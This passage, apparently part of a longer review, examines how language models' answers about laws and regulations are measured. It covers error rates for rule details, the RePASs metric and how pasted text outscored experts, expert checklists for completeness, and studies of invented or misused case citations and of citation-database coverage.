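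The model also got the certification rule wrong, but it is unclear how. According to the paper's main text, the model omitted the rule entirely. An appendix of typical failures includes one answer that requires certification for all operators, without the 50 MPa condition, and another in which operators "should receive training". These answers may come from different runs. Omitting the whole rule would hide a violation at a facility operating at 75 MPa, while dropping only the condition would change nothing there because its operators need certificates anyway.

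### When the whole rule is missing

The definition of the DER does not specify how to score a rule that the model leaves out. In the example of the two market rules, a model might give the wrong temperature and not mention generators. On the most natural reading, a missing detail differs from the correct one, so the omitted rule adds five errors and the DER is 6/10 (0.60). If graders compare only the rules that the model stated, the DER is 1/5 (0.20). If they include the missing details in the total but do not count them as errors, it is 1/10 (0.10).

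The error rates by type put a rough upper limit on the share of rules that are missing. If every rule has all five details and each missing rule counts as five errors, one of each type, that share cannot exceed the lowest of the five rates, which is 0.24 for scope. Within that limit, missing rules could account for anywhere from hardly any to most of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

Studies classify a dropped condition differently. DetailBench counts it as a hallucinated detail, while *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), which classifies the errors of older models on Vietnamese legal texts, counts a missing condition or exception as an omission. Adding an omission rate from one study to a DER from another would therefore count some errors twice.

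As with recall, invented rules don't affect the DER, because the formula covers only the correct details. A model that reported both market rules perfectly and then made up ten more would still score 0, the best possible result.

### Tests on 2026 models

There does not seem to be a published DER for any model released in 2026. The evidence on thresholds comes mostly from closed-book tests, such as Feng's questions about Medicaid limits and the audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). In that audit, wrong numeric thresholds were the most common confirmed error in GPT-5.4's answers.

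The closest test of obligation levels is *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, which uses the same family of Chinese standards as DetailBench. It plants 7,306 errors in 488 documents and tests whether 14 models can find them. GPT-5.5 found 82% of the scope errors, where a clause goes beyond the standard's stated scope. The best result for wrongly used verbs such as "shall", "should" and "may" was 42%, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 almost level. Across all error types, GPT-5.6 Sol found 52% of the errors and human reviewers found 83%.

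These rates measure how often the models spot errors, not how often they would turn "shall" into "should" themselves. Spotting the error is in some ways harder, because the model has no original to compare with and must work out from context that "should" is too weak. It also gets no credit for finding the right sentence if it names the wrong type of error. Still, a 42% success rate is a reason not to rely on a second model to catch a weakened duty by reading the answer alone.

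Conditions and exceptions have had more attention, usually in tests where the model must apply a rule to a case. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules in which one exception overrides another. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 7 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft law, each time by rejecting a case that qualified. It got none of the seven right in ten further attempts at each. By April, the error rate under the same model name had dropped to 1.5%, so results can go out of date within weeks. Simpson and colleagues' company, Aethis, is developing a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they stand to benefit from evidence of such failures, but they did report the improvement.

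Some models misapply exceptions. In *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can apply written policies to chatbot conversations, a common failure was applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. *RuleWeaver* (2026) describes a model that found the relevant facts about unpaid fees but took the exception to mean the opposite of what it said.

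Errors with exceptions are difficult to fix with an instruction. When Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but it wrongly approved 20 cases that it had previously got right. Its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

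## Measuring what an answer leaves out

In the market-fee example, a grader can check a false turnover limit against section 12, but if the answer omits the alcohol exception, there is no statement about it to check. To catch the omission, someone first has to list the points the answer should contain. Measures of completeness differ mainly in where that list comes from.

Without a list of what an answer should contain, language models are bad at spotting omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and had models review them. The models caught wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a comparison that subtracted false alarms on flawless keys, the detection rate was 30% for additions and 9% for omissions, and the margin of error on the 9% includes zero. A reviewer can question an entry on the page,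 but has to work out the whole list again to find a missing one. That explanation should also apply to legal answer keys, though the study did not use any.

Omissions are easier to find when there is a source document, because a reviewer can check whether each point in it appears in the answer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) relies on such a source to study omissions in AI-written clinical notes. RePASs is an attempt to automate the same idea for regulations.

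### RePASs, step by step

Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RegNLP in Action*, introduced RePASs (Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score) to grade answers about regulations without a reference answer from an expert. The software compares the answer with the passages that the search step retrieved:

1. Entailment (E). An entailment model compares each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the passages. For every answer sentence, the software keeps the highest probability that some passage sentence supports it. E is the average of these probabilities.
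2. Contradiction (C). The software does the same with the probability that a passage sentence contradicts the answer sentence.
3. Obligation coverage (O). A classifier picks out the passage sentences that state an obligation. A larger entailment model then estimates whether each obligation follows from a sentence of the answer. If the probability is above 0.7 for at least one sentence, the obligation counts as covered. O is the share of obligations covered.
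4. Total. The three numbers go into one formula:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the passages contain four obligations and the answer has two sentences. The sentences' highest entailment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, so E is 0.8. Their highest contradiction probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, so C is 0.2. The answer covers one of the four obligations, so O is 0.25. The total is (0.8 − 0.2 + 0.25 + 1)/3, or 0.62. If the model added the three missing obligations without changing E or C, the total would rise to 0.87.

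O is the only part of the score that measures omissions, and it can change the total by at most a third. A model could leave out every obligation and still score 0.67, for instance by copying a definition from the passages.

The classifier's list also only roughly matches what the question requires. It includes every obligation in the passages, even irrelevant ones, so a short and relevant answer loses points. It may well omit the alcohol exception, which imposes no duty. If the search step misses a passage, the obligations in it are not on the list, and an answer that leaves them out loses no points. RePASs therefore measures completeness relative to the retrieved text, much as faithfulness measures accuracy relative to it.

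Working sentence by sentence also causes problems with two normal ways to write a good summary. If an answer splits an obligation across two sentences, neither sentence may cover it on its own. If an answer combines two provisions in one sentence, there may be no single sentence in the passage that supports it.

### What the published scores are made of

Gokhan and colleagues developed RePASs alongside ObliQA, a set of 27,869 questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone with its own regulator. The rulebooks' 40 documents contain about 640,000 words, and putting them into a standard format took more than 300 hours. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from passages of the rulebooks, and an entailment model filtered out passages that did not fit their question. Experts who reviewed a small sample approved all the questions but judged only 86% of the linked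 passages relevant.

About three-quarters of the questions in ObliQA (21,187) are linked to a single passage, and only 61 are linked to six. A complete answer to most of the questions therefore does not require collecting duties from several passages, the task in which omissions seem most likely in practice.

The two scores that later work usually starts from are 0.583 for a baseline system and 0.859 for human experts. The baseline's components are 0.769 for entailment, 0.238 for contradiction and 0.220 for obligation coverage:

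(0.769 − 0.238 + 0.220 + 1) / 3 = 0.584

The difference from the published figure is only rounding. For the experts:

(0.837 − 0.260 + 1.000 + 1) / 3 = 0.859

The leaderboard of a later competition lists the baseline as "GPT-4o", but Gokhan and colleagues identify it as a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

These totals look closer together than they should because even an irrelevant answer scores above zero. Suppose a compliance officer asks about capital requirements and the model replies with a museum's opening hours. The passages neither support nor contradict this answer, and it covers no obligation, so all three components are zero and the score is (0 − 0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. An answer can score lower only if its contradiction score exceeds its entailment and coverage scores combined. The baseline is 0.25 above this irrelevant answer, and the experts are 0.53 above it.

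The components are more informative than the total. The clearest difference is in coverage of the obligations, where the baseline covered 22% and the experts covered all of them, though the experts had supplied the relevant obligations along with their answers. The experts did slightly worse than the baseline on contradiction, probably because the entailment model misclassified some of their sentences, since ADGM's own experts are unlikely to have contradicted the rulebooks that often. C keeps the highest probability across all the passage sentences, so a single misclassification is enough to raise it.

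On ObliQA's own test questions, a GPT-4 Turbo system scored 0.470, about 0.11 below the 0.583 result. Its obligation coverage was 0.222, so it omitted almost the same share of obligations as in that result, but its entailment was 0.320 instead of 0.769.

### Pasted sentences that outscored the experts

In the RIRAG-2025 competition, research teams built systems to find the relevant ADGM passages and answer 446 unseen questions. The competition measured answer quality with RePASs. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes three entries that used the same search step but produced their answers differently.

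One entry, called naive obligation concatenation, scored 0.947 on RePASs without writing any text of its own. It ran the RePASs classifier on the retrieved passages and joined the sentences that were marked as obligations. A stallholder who asked such a system about the market fee might get a string of rules on food temperature, waste and generator noise.

Another entry tried to turn the same obligations into fluent prose. GPT-4o-mini answered the question once for each obligation, with up to three attempts if the RePASs test found that the reply did not cover it. The software then joined the replies. The entry scored 0.562.

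For the remaining entry, "verify and refine", GPT-4o wrote several answers and the software kept the one with the highest RePASs score. The software deleted sentences with an above-average contradiction score, and GPT-4o worked in any obligations still missing. The result was readable and scored 0.639.

| Answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
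| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Pasted obligations | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Obligations rewritten as prose | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Verify and refine | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |

Pasting scores well on all three components. Each pasted sentence is supported by its original in the passages, and obligations from one regulator seldom conflict. Coverage is nearly perfect because the same classifier produced both the answer and the list of what the answer should contain. The formula does not use the question, so no component measures whether the answer addresses it. Two other teams scored even higher, 0.973 and 0.971, with similar component scores. Chasandras and colleagues suspect that any system scoring above the experts may be exploiting a flaw in the metric.

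Rewriting the obligations cut entailment from 0.986 to 0.375 and coverage from 0.951 to 0.423. GPT-4o-mini may have distorted the rules, or the entailment models may have failed to recognise faithful paraphrases. Chasandras and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that RePASs is very sensitive to style, though the scores alone cannot show which is right. By RePASs' count, the rewritten answers covered nearly twice as many obligations as the baseline and had less than half its contradiction score, but they ranked lower because their entailment was so poor.

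Verify and refine also scored much lower than the baseline on entailment, but it made up for this with the lowest contradiction score in the table and more than double the baseline's coverage. The system used RePASs to choose and edit its answers, so its score is not independent evidence that they were good. In the team's own runs, picking the best of several answers raised the score from 0.506 to 0.611, and editing raised it further to 0.646. The editing might also delete a correct exception as a contradiction, because a general rule and its exception often contradict each other when read separately.

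The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. When GPT-4o-mini received only the extracted obligations, a tailored prompt raised its score from 0.413 to 0.512. That gain is larger than verify-and-refine's lead over the baseline.

All this makes a RePASs total hard to interpret, although researchers still use it. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed-book answers had a RePASs total within 0.011 of that for answers written from retrieved passages. Obligation coverage is worth reading on its own if someone has checked that the answers are not just pasted text.

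### Lists written by people

Alternatively, an expert can decide what each answer needs, most simply by providing a reference answer. A judge compares the model's answer with it and gives a single verdict, as with the completeness label of Franzone and colleagues. *Thomson* (2026) describes a tax benchmark along these lines, in which each question comes with source documents and an expert-vetted answer, and the grading covers completeness as well as the conclusion. A single verdict takes little work to produce, but it doesn't distinguish an answer that lacks one of five conditions from one that lacks four.

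A checklist solves this by splitting the reference answer into separate points. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, wrote 110 questions about the EU AI Act, each with up to five criteria that an answer passes or fails. One question asks when a general-purpose AI model counts as having "systemic risk". The answer must mention high-impact capabilities, the presumption that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission's power to designate a model. It must also say that either route is sufficient. In early tests, an LLM judge using such criteria agreed with the question's writer more than a judge comparing the answer with a prose reference did.

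Virgolin and colleagues calculate two scores from the same verdicts. The loose score is the share of all criteria passed, and the strict score is the share of questions on which the answer passes every criterion. If every question had four criteria and a model always missed exactly one, its loose score would be 75% and its strict score zero. The strict score is usually the better guide for someone who will act on the answer, because missing a single requirement, such as a deadline, can still cause harm.

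A checklist for the market-fee question might contain four criteria, namely the conclusion that an exemption is possible, the €20,000 limit, the registration deadline and the alcohol exception. The answer that would count as "accurate" under Magesh and colleagues' definitions meets three of these criteria but fails the strict test.

The benchmark was first used in a competition between May and August 2026. Five purpose-built assistants competed with three off-the-shelf systems, two of which ran on GPT-5.5. Only two of the five consistently beat the off-the-shelf systems. The overall ranking also counts citations, tone and speed, so a higher-ranked system did not necessarily give more complete answers.

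*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer checklists, averaging 19 criteria for each of 649 questions on Chinese law. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a response can lose points for saying something wrong or unsafe. In one example, the question is who gets paid first when a car is subject to a repairer's lien, a registered mortgage and a later pledge. The model earned 26 points for ranking the three claims correctly and explaining why, but nothing on the criteria for citing the relevant articles of the Civil Code or advising the user to check the registration documents.

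LexRubric scores completeness separately, using 1,505 criteria about key facts, legal elements, procedures, risks and exceptions. Of the 18 models tested, Kimi K2.6 scored highest, with 74% of the available points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70%, GPT-5.2 64% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 54%. The study appeared in June 2026 and developers have since released newer models, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to current performance.

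An omission can lower the other scores too. A model earns accuracy points by making correct statements, so it misses them whether it says something wrong or says nothing. GPT-5.2's score of only 38% for legal accuracy therefore does not mean that most of its legal statements were false. Someone who wants to know how often a model misleads users would have to look at the negative criteria separately.

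Recall of key facts is measured with a checklist that has no penalties. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) took 115 questions from German university tax law exams and split the model solutions into statements worth 1,035.5 points in total. An LLM judge compared each statement with the answer and gave full or partial credit. As in Wang and colleagues' scoring, false statements in an answer did not lower the total. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, earned 39% of the points. A 28-billion-parameter model that Wind and colleagues had trained on German tax law earned 28%, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22%. These are old models and the exams were difficult, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

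A list can also contain provisions instead of facts. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* introduces RegOps-Bench, a test based on Korean rules for research funding, in which a system must find every article that governs a question and state what each one contributes. Software can check a list of article numbers without judging wording. But a model that cites article 12 and omits its exception would get full marks for finding the right provision, so the claims drawn from each article also need checking.

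### Disagreement about what belongs on the list

Expert lists are expensive. Chen, Li and colleagues paid about $154,000 for annotations on 872 questions, with a different legal expert in each of three rounds. Only 649 questions passed quality control, so each usable question cost about $237.

Experts also disagree about what an answer needs. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, split answers about contracts into single pieces of information and had lawyers tag each piece as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, then add any important information that was missing. Reviewing answers about regulations is a similar task, since the reviewer also has the full text and must decide which parts the question calls for.

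In the answers, written by the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lawyers tagged 901 points as correct, 24 as incorrect and 362 as irrelevant, and they added 857 missing ones. Of all the points tagged correct or incorrect, 97% were correct. Recall, the share of correct and missing points that the answers included, was only 51% (901 of 1,758). A review that looked only for false statements would have overlooked the 857 missing points.

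It is harder to say how many of the 857 were serious. In one example, the question is "What are the payment terms?" and the point tagged as missing is that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. A sentence saying that the order form may set different payment terms is tagged irrelevant. Another lawyer could reasonably disagree with both tags. Enguehard and colleagues measured the agreement between two reviewers on 150 answers. Dividing the answers into points raised their agreement on correctness from 0.77 to 0.88. Their agreement on relevance, which in this study includes omissions, rose only from 0.53 to 0.54.

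Separating essential points from useful ones can limit the dispute. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert checklists for law and finance, ranks its criteria by importance. The top level contains only what an answer needs to be correct and sufficient, while points at a lower level improve an answer but are not necessary. Two lawyers who disagree about whether to mention late payment might still agree that it is not essential.

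Having a model write the checklist would save money, but the model can leave points out of the checklist just as it does in answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports on 43,227 scored items from a system in real use, where model-written answer keys had about ten times as many omissions as additions. A checklist with missing points makes answers look more complete than they are. Letting a model reason before it writes the list can help. For GPT-5.1, this nearly closed the gap between judging single entries and listing them all, but only where a simple rule defined the list, which is the case for few legal questions.

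Finding omissions without a checklist is no more dependable. Enguehard and colleagues tested three versions of their instructions on Claude Haiku, a small model. It flagged 445, 74 and 425 missing points, while the lawyers found 857.

### Burying the point in excess text

A model can raise its recall by including everything. The pasted obligations from RIRAG-2025 left out almost nothing on the classifier's list, but they did not answer the question. Ordinary answers have the same fault to a lesser degree. In the LeMAJ study, the lawyers tagged 28% of the 1,287 points in the models' answers as irrelevant. A stallholder who has to read three paragraphs about registration procedures before the alcohol exception may stop before she reaches it, which has the same effect on her as leaving it out.

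Enguehard and colleagues calculate precision, the share of correct points that are relevant, along with recall. Precision penalizes padding with true but useless statements, which a test of correctness alone would not. From the pooled tags, precision is 901/(901 + 362), or 71%, and F1 is about 0.60. These figures depend on the lawyers' judgements of relevance, on which agreement was low.

Virgolin and colleagues use a cruder measure that needs no judgement. If an answer is longer than the expert's reference answer, its conciseness score is the reference length divided by the answer's length. An answer of 200 words where the expert needed 50 scores 25 out of 100, while an answer shorter than the expert's loses nothing. They score citations similarly, so if a question calls for two articles and the model cites those two plus eight others, its references score 20 out of 100 for conciseness.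 This penalises answers that include the right articles among many unnecessary ones.

The penalty for length lowers the overall score less than it might seem to, because the overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures. If every answer were four times too long but perfect in every other respect, the overall score would be 84. A user might well prefer a long, complete answer to a concise one that omits a condition.

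Word counts also don't show where in the answer the needed point appears. Wang and colleagues' judge read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so a point made later counted as missing. This cut-off is crude and would unfairly penalize a long but necessary explanation, but it does penalize an answer for leaving the decisive condition until the end.

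## Invented and misused citations

Citations are easier to check than omissions because they identify where to look. US lawyers cite a court decision in a form such as *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, 995 F.2d 348, 352 (2d Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, a series of law reports, and the cited passage is on page 352. The brackets give the court and the year. Any of these parts can be wrong while the rest are right, and the decision may not support the statement it is cited for.

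### Five kinds of citation error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort citation errors in US court filings into five kinds. (They are a Princeton team, not the group behind DetailBench.)

- Non-existent citation: there is no such case. A plaintiff in Nevada who was representing himself or herself cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real decision.
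- Mismatched name: the name belongs to one case and the reference to another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case.
- Wrong page: the case is right, but the page does not contain the quotation or point. For instance, the citation gives page 511 when the passage is on page 514.
- Altered quotation: the words in quotation marks do not appear in the decision. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it.
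- Misrepresented content: the case exists but does not support the statement. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on the need to identify the exact defamatory words, which the decision does not discuss.

The evidence for the wrong-page category is thin. The court decision that Liu and colleagues cite for it concerns a lawyer who gave no page numbers.

The same errors can occur with a rule set. In the market-fee example, a model could cite a nonexistent section 112, or wrongly describe section 12 as the rule on waste collection. It could also cite the wrong sentence of section 12, put quotation marks around its own paraphrase, or cite the section as proof that every stallholder is exempt. The last error would do the most harm, because it would give the stallholder a false idea of the law. A paraphrase in quotation marks might not mislead her, although a court would object to it.

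None of the five kinds covers an accurately cited decision that a higher court has since overruled. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists such "bad law" as a separate mistake, alongside fake citations and misstated cases. To catch it, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each decision.

### Eight ChatGPT models, 92 drafting tasks

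Liu and colleagues measured how often models produce the first two kinds of error. They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They wrote the prompts by working backwards from real filings that contained invented citations. In one task, the model had to write an objection to a recommendation that a woman pay the court's filing fee, and cite relevant cases.

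The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues looked them up in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and in Westlaw, a commercial one. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best model, a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because if each model produced about 1,000 citations, the two rates correspond to roughly 12 and 66 false ones. GPT-5.1 still did much better than GPT-3.5, so the increase reversed only part of the earlier improvement. The test didn't include any models from 2026.

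GPT-5.1 may have done worse partly because newer models cite more obscure cases, which are harder to remember correctly. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. But obscurity is not the whole explanation, because the GPT-4o models drew on the widest range of cases and one of them had the lowest error rate.

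These rates are per citation, but courts receive whole documents. The eight models averaged about 11 citations per document, and newer models included more than older ones. If a document has ten citations and each has an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or 49%. At 1.23%, it is 12%. False citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures, but a small rate per citation can still leave a large share of filings with at least one false citation.

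These rates are lower bounds, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. They did not count wrong pages, altered quotations or misrepresented content, so the lawyer's use of *Blackwell v. Eskin* would have counted as correct. Nobody read the 8,000 cases to see whether they supported the text, so the full error rate is unknown.

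However, the rates are a lower bound only for these 92 tasks. The tasks came from filings in which an AI tool had already made errors, so they may be harder than ordinary legal drafting.

### How well models catch the errors

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test whether language models can find false citations. They took 1,000 of the texts from 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of these texts. The other 300 are statements by older language models about what a particular case decided. Liu and colleagues checked these statements against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

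Altogether the texts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. The researchers set aside 390 texts for testing. They ran most models as agents, which could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web and read court opinions, with a limit of 30 steps per text. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, with similar tools. This table gives the results for four of the six agents, in per cent:

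| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: non-existent citation | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 58.1 |
| Recall: mismatched name | 100 | 83.8 | 100 | 49.1 |
| Recall: wrong page | 52.8 | 3.6 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 31.0 |
| Recall: misrepresented content | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 45.8 |
| Recall: all errors | 84.4 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 41.1 |
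| Precision | 40.8 | 76.1 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| F1 | 55.0 | 68.8 | 27.0 | 18.6 |

GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) found the most errors. Its recall was 58.2% without search tools and 26 percentage points higher with them. It caught every non-existent case, but these were probably easier to spot than the ones chatbots invent. Liu and colleagues created the test cases by naming series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which an attentive reader could reject without searching. A chatbot is more likely to invent a case in a real series.

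The altered quotations may have the opposite problem, because only one or two words were replaced with synonyms, whereas the false quotation from *Chambers* did not appear in the decision at all.

Five of the six agents that Liu and colleagues tested were worse at detecting wrong page citations than misrepresented content, although the paper concludes that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect. This is mainly because free copies of court opinions often lack the page numbers of the printed reports, and has little to do with legal reasoning. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text.

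#### What a precision of 41% means for the person checking

GPT-5's F1 score of 55.0% is surprisingly low for a recall of 84.4%, and precision accounts for the difference. Rearranging the F1 formula gives:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

This matches the published precision of 40.8%. About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms.

The recall figures imply that the test texts contained 314 errors, of which GPT-5 found 265 and missed 49. With a precision of 40.8%, it must have raised about 650 flags, of which about 385 were false. That is roughly one false alarm per text, and half of the texts had no more than two citations. A user would have to check about 650 flagged passages to find the 265 errors.

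Real briefs should contain far fewer errors than these texts, so a much smaller share of the flags would be genuine. If the same 390 texts had a tenth as many errors and GPT-5 raised the same number of false alarms, only about 26 of its 411 flags, or 6%, would be genuine. A clerk who has to dismiss about fifteen false alarms for each genuine flag may stop reading the flags carefully.

Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised far fewer flags, about 260, of which about 60 were false. It also missed about 117 errors, more than twice as many as GPT-5. Its F1 is higher, but F1 weights false alarms and missed errors equally, and the person checking may not. Switching from Opus to GPT-5 would mean reading nearly six more flags for each additional error found. This could be worthwhile for a lawyer who faces sanctions over one invented case, though perhaps not for a court clerk screening hundreds of filings.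 The two models ran in different agent software, so the comparison does not show which model is better.

Checking is also slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per text, or more than four per citation. At that rate, the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected, which has over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000 steps. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the texts, which explains 18 of its 49 misses. It wasted some steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 40% of the texts.

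Some flags that looked like false alarms had caught the lawyers' own mistakes. GPT-5 found more than ten typos in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and Liu and colleagues corrected their answer key accordingly.

#### Real cases that the database lacks

The test texts include 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, mostly because they use the numbering of a commercial database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 flagged 10.9%. The weaker models seem to have treated a failed search as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere. For example, when CourtListener had no record of *Walters v. Benedict College*, GPT-5 searched the web and found a later court document that cited the case.

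A simple program cannot reliably identify invented citations by checking whether a database lookup fails. Liu and colleagues collected briefs that lawyers wrote before ChatGPT existed, and CourtListener's lookup tool failed to find 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations in them. A program that counted every failed lookup as an invention would have reported about 10% of these citations as false.

### How the reference database changes the result

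Ukrainian law provides the clearest measurement of this problem, and there the citations are to articles of statutes. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, tests a score called citation grounding, which is the share of an answer's citations that appear in a reference database:

citation grounding = citations found in the database / all citations in the answer

If an answer cites five articles and the database contains four of them, the score is 0.8. The score does not depend on what the cited articles say, so despite its name it measures neither groundedness as Magesh and colleagues define it nor faithfulness.

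Ovcharov put 100 legal questions to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Pixtral Large, Amazon Nova Pro and Amazon Nova Lite. A program extracted the citations from the 400 answers and looked them up in a database of provisions that Ukrainian courts had cited in their decisions. The sparse version of the database, from May 2026, drew on about 33,000 decisions and listed 21,736 provisions. Ten weeks later, a routine update had expanded it to 58 million decisions and 316,899 provisions. Ovcharov then scored the same 400 answers again:

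| Model | Score, sparse database | Score, dense database | Citations not found, sparse | Citations not found, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 129 of 483 | 1 of 483 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 90 of 424 | 1 of 424 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 87 of 386 | 1 of 386 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 80 of 361 | 1 of 361 |

Checking the same answers against the dense database instead of the sparse one reduced the share of citations that appeared to be false from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%.

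The differences between fields of law almost disappeared with the dense database. In the first result, which used the sparse database, models scored perfectly on constitutional law and poorly on family and labour law. The sparse database contained few articles from the family and labour codes, and the program accepted every constitutional citation without looking it up. The pattern had seemed plausible because fewer family and labour disputes reach the higher courts. The overall range had also seemed plausible because it was similar to one Ovcharov had published in an earlier version of the paper, and close to the 17–33% of answers that Magesh and colleagues had labelled as hallucinated in US legal research tools.

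For example, a chatbot that Ovcharov analysed separately answered a question about customs offences by citing articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which make up the chapter on that subject. The sparse database had none of the six articles, so the answer scored zero.

#### Why rarely cited articles go missing

The two databases differ in more than size, since the dense one also covers laws outside the main codes. To isolate the effect of size, Ovcharov simulated smaller databases by drawing citation records at random from the dense one. If each record has a probability p of being kept, and courts have cited an article k times, the probability that the article appears in the smaller database is:

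P(article present) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k records are lost. The sparse database had about 467,000 records and the dense one 331 million, so p is about 0.0014. An article that courts have cited 1,000 times then has a 75% chance of appearing in the sparse database, compared with 13% for an article cited 100 times and just over 1% for one cited ten times. A model that correctly cites a seldom-used article therefore looks less reliable than one that cites only well-known provisions.

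At the size of the sparse database, the simulation predicted the models' scores to within 0.018 on average. The formula uses only how often courts cite each article and no information about the models, so coverage explains nearly all of the apparent error rate. Every model's score came within 0.05 of its final value at about 9.6 million records, and within 0.02 at 54 million. These thresholds apply only to this collection. Real databases also grow court by court or year by year rather than at random, and Ovcharov has not tested that pattern.

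#### Why the scores do not rank the models

Haiku came first with the sparse database and third with the dense one, but neither ranking means much. Ovcharov checked them with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular questions asked. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates each model's average. It does this 5,000 times. If one model is ahead of another in nearly all of the draws, the difference is probably real. None of the six pairs of models passed this test at the 95% level, at any database size.

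The table shows that each model had exactly one citation that the dense database lacked. The scores differ because Ovcharov averages over answers, so a missing citation lowers the score more when the answer has few others. Nova Lite's seems to have been the only citation in its answer, which took that answer's score to zero and lowered the average by 1/91, or 0.011 (the average excludes nine answers that had no citations). Nova Pro's was probably one of about ten in its answer, so it lowered the average by only 0.001. A random draw also leaves out the question with the missing citation 37% of the time, and the model then gets a perfect score.

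The method of averaging matters with the sparse database too. Haiku had the best average per answer, but when all citations were counted together, 27% of its citations were missing, compared with 21–23% for the others.

With more than 100 questions, small differences between the models might become measurable. But if nearly every citation exists, the models can differ only slightly on a score based on existence.

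#### Which database was right

The sparse database had flagged 54 different citations in answers from LEX Chat, a legal chatbot run by Ovcharov's own company. He looked them up in a separate register of legislation, compiled from the statutes themselves, and all 54 were real articles. He had left LEX Chat out of the comparison because it searches the same court decisions he used to build the database.

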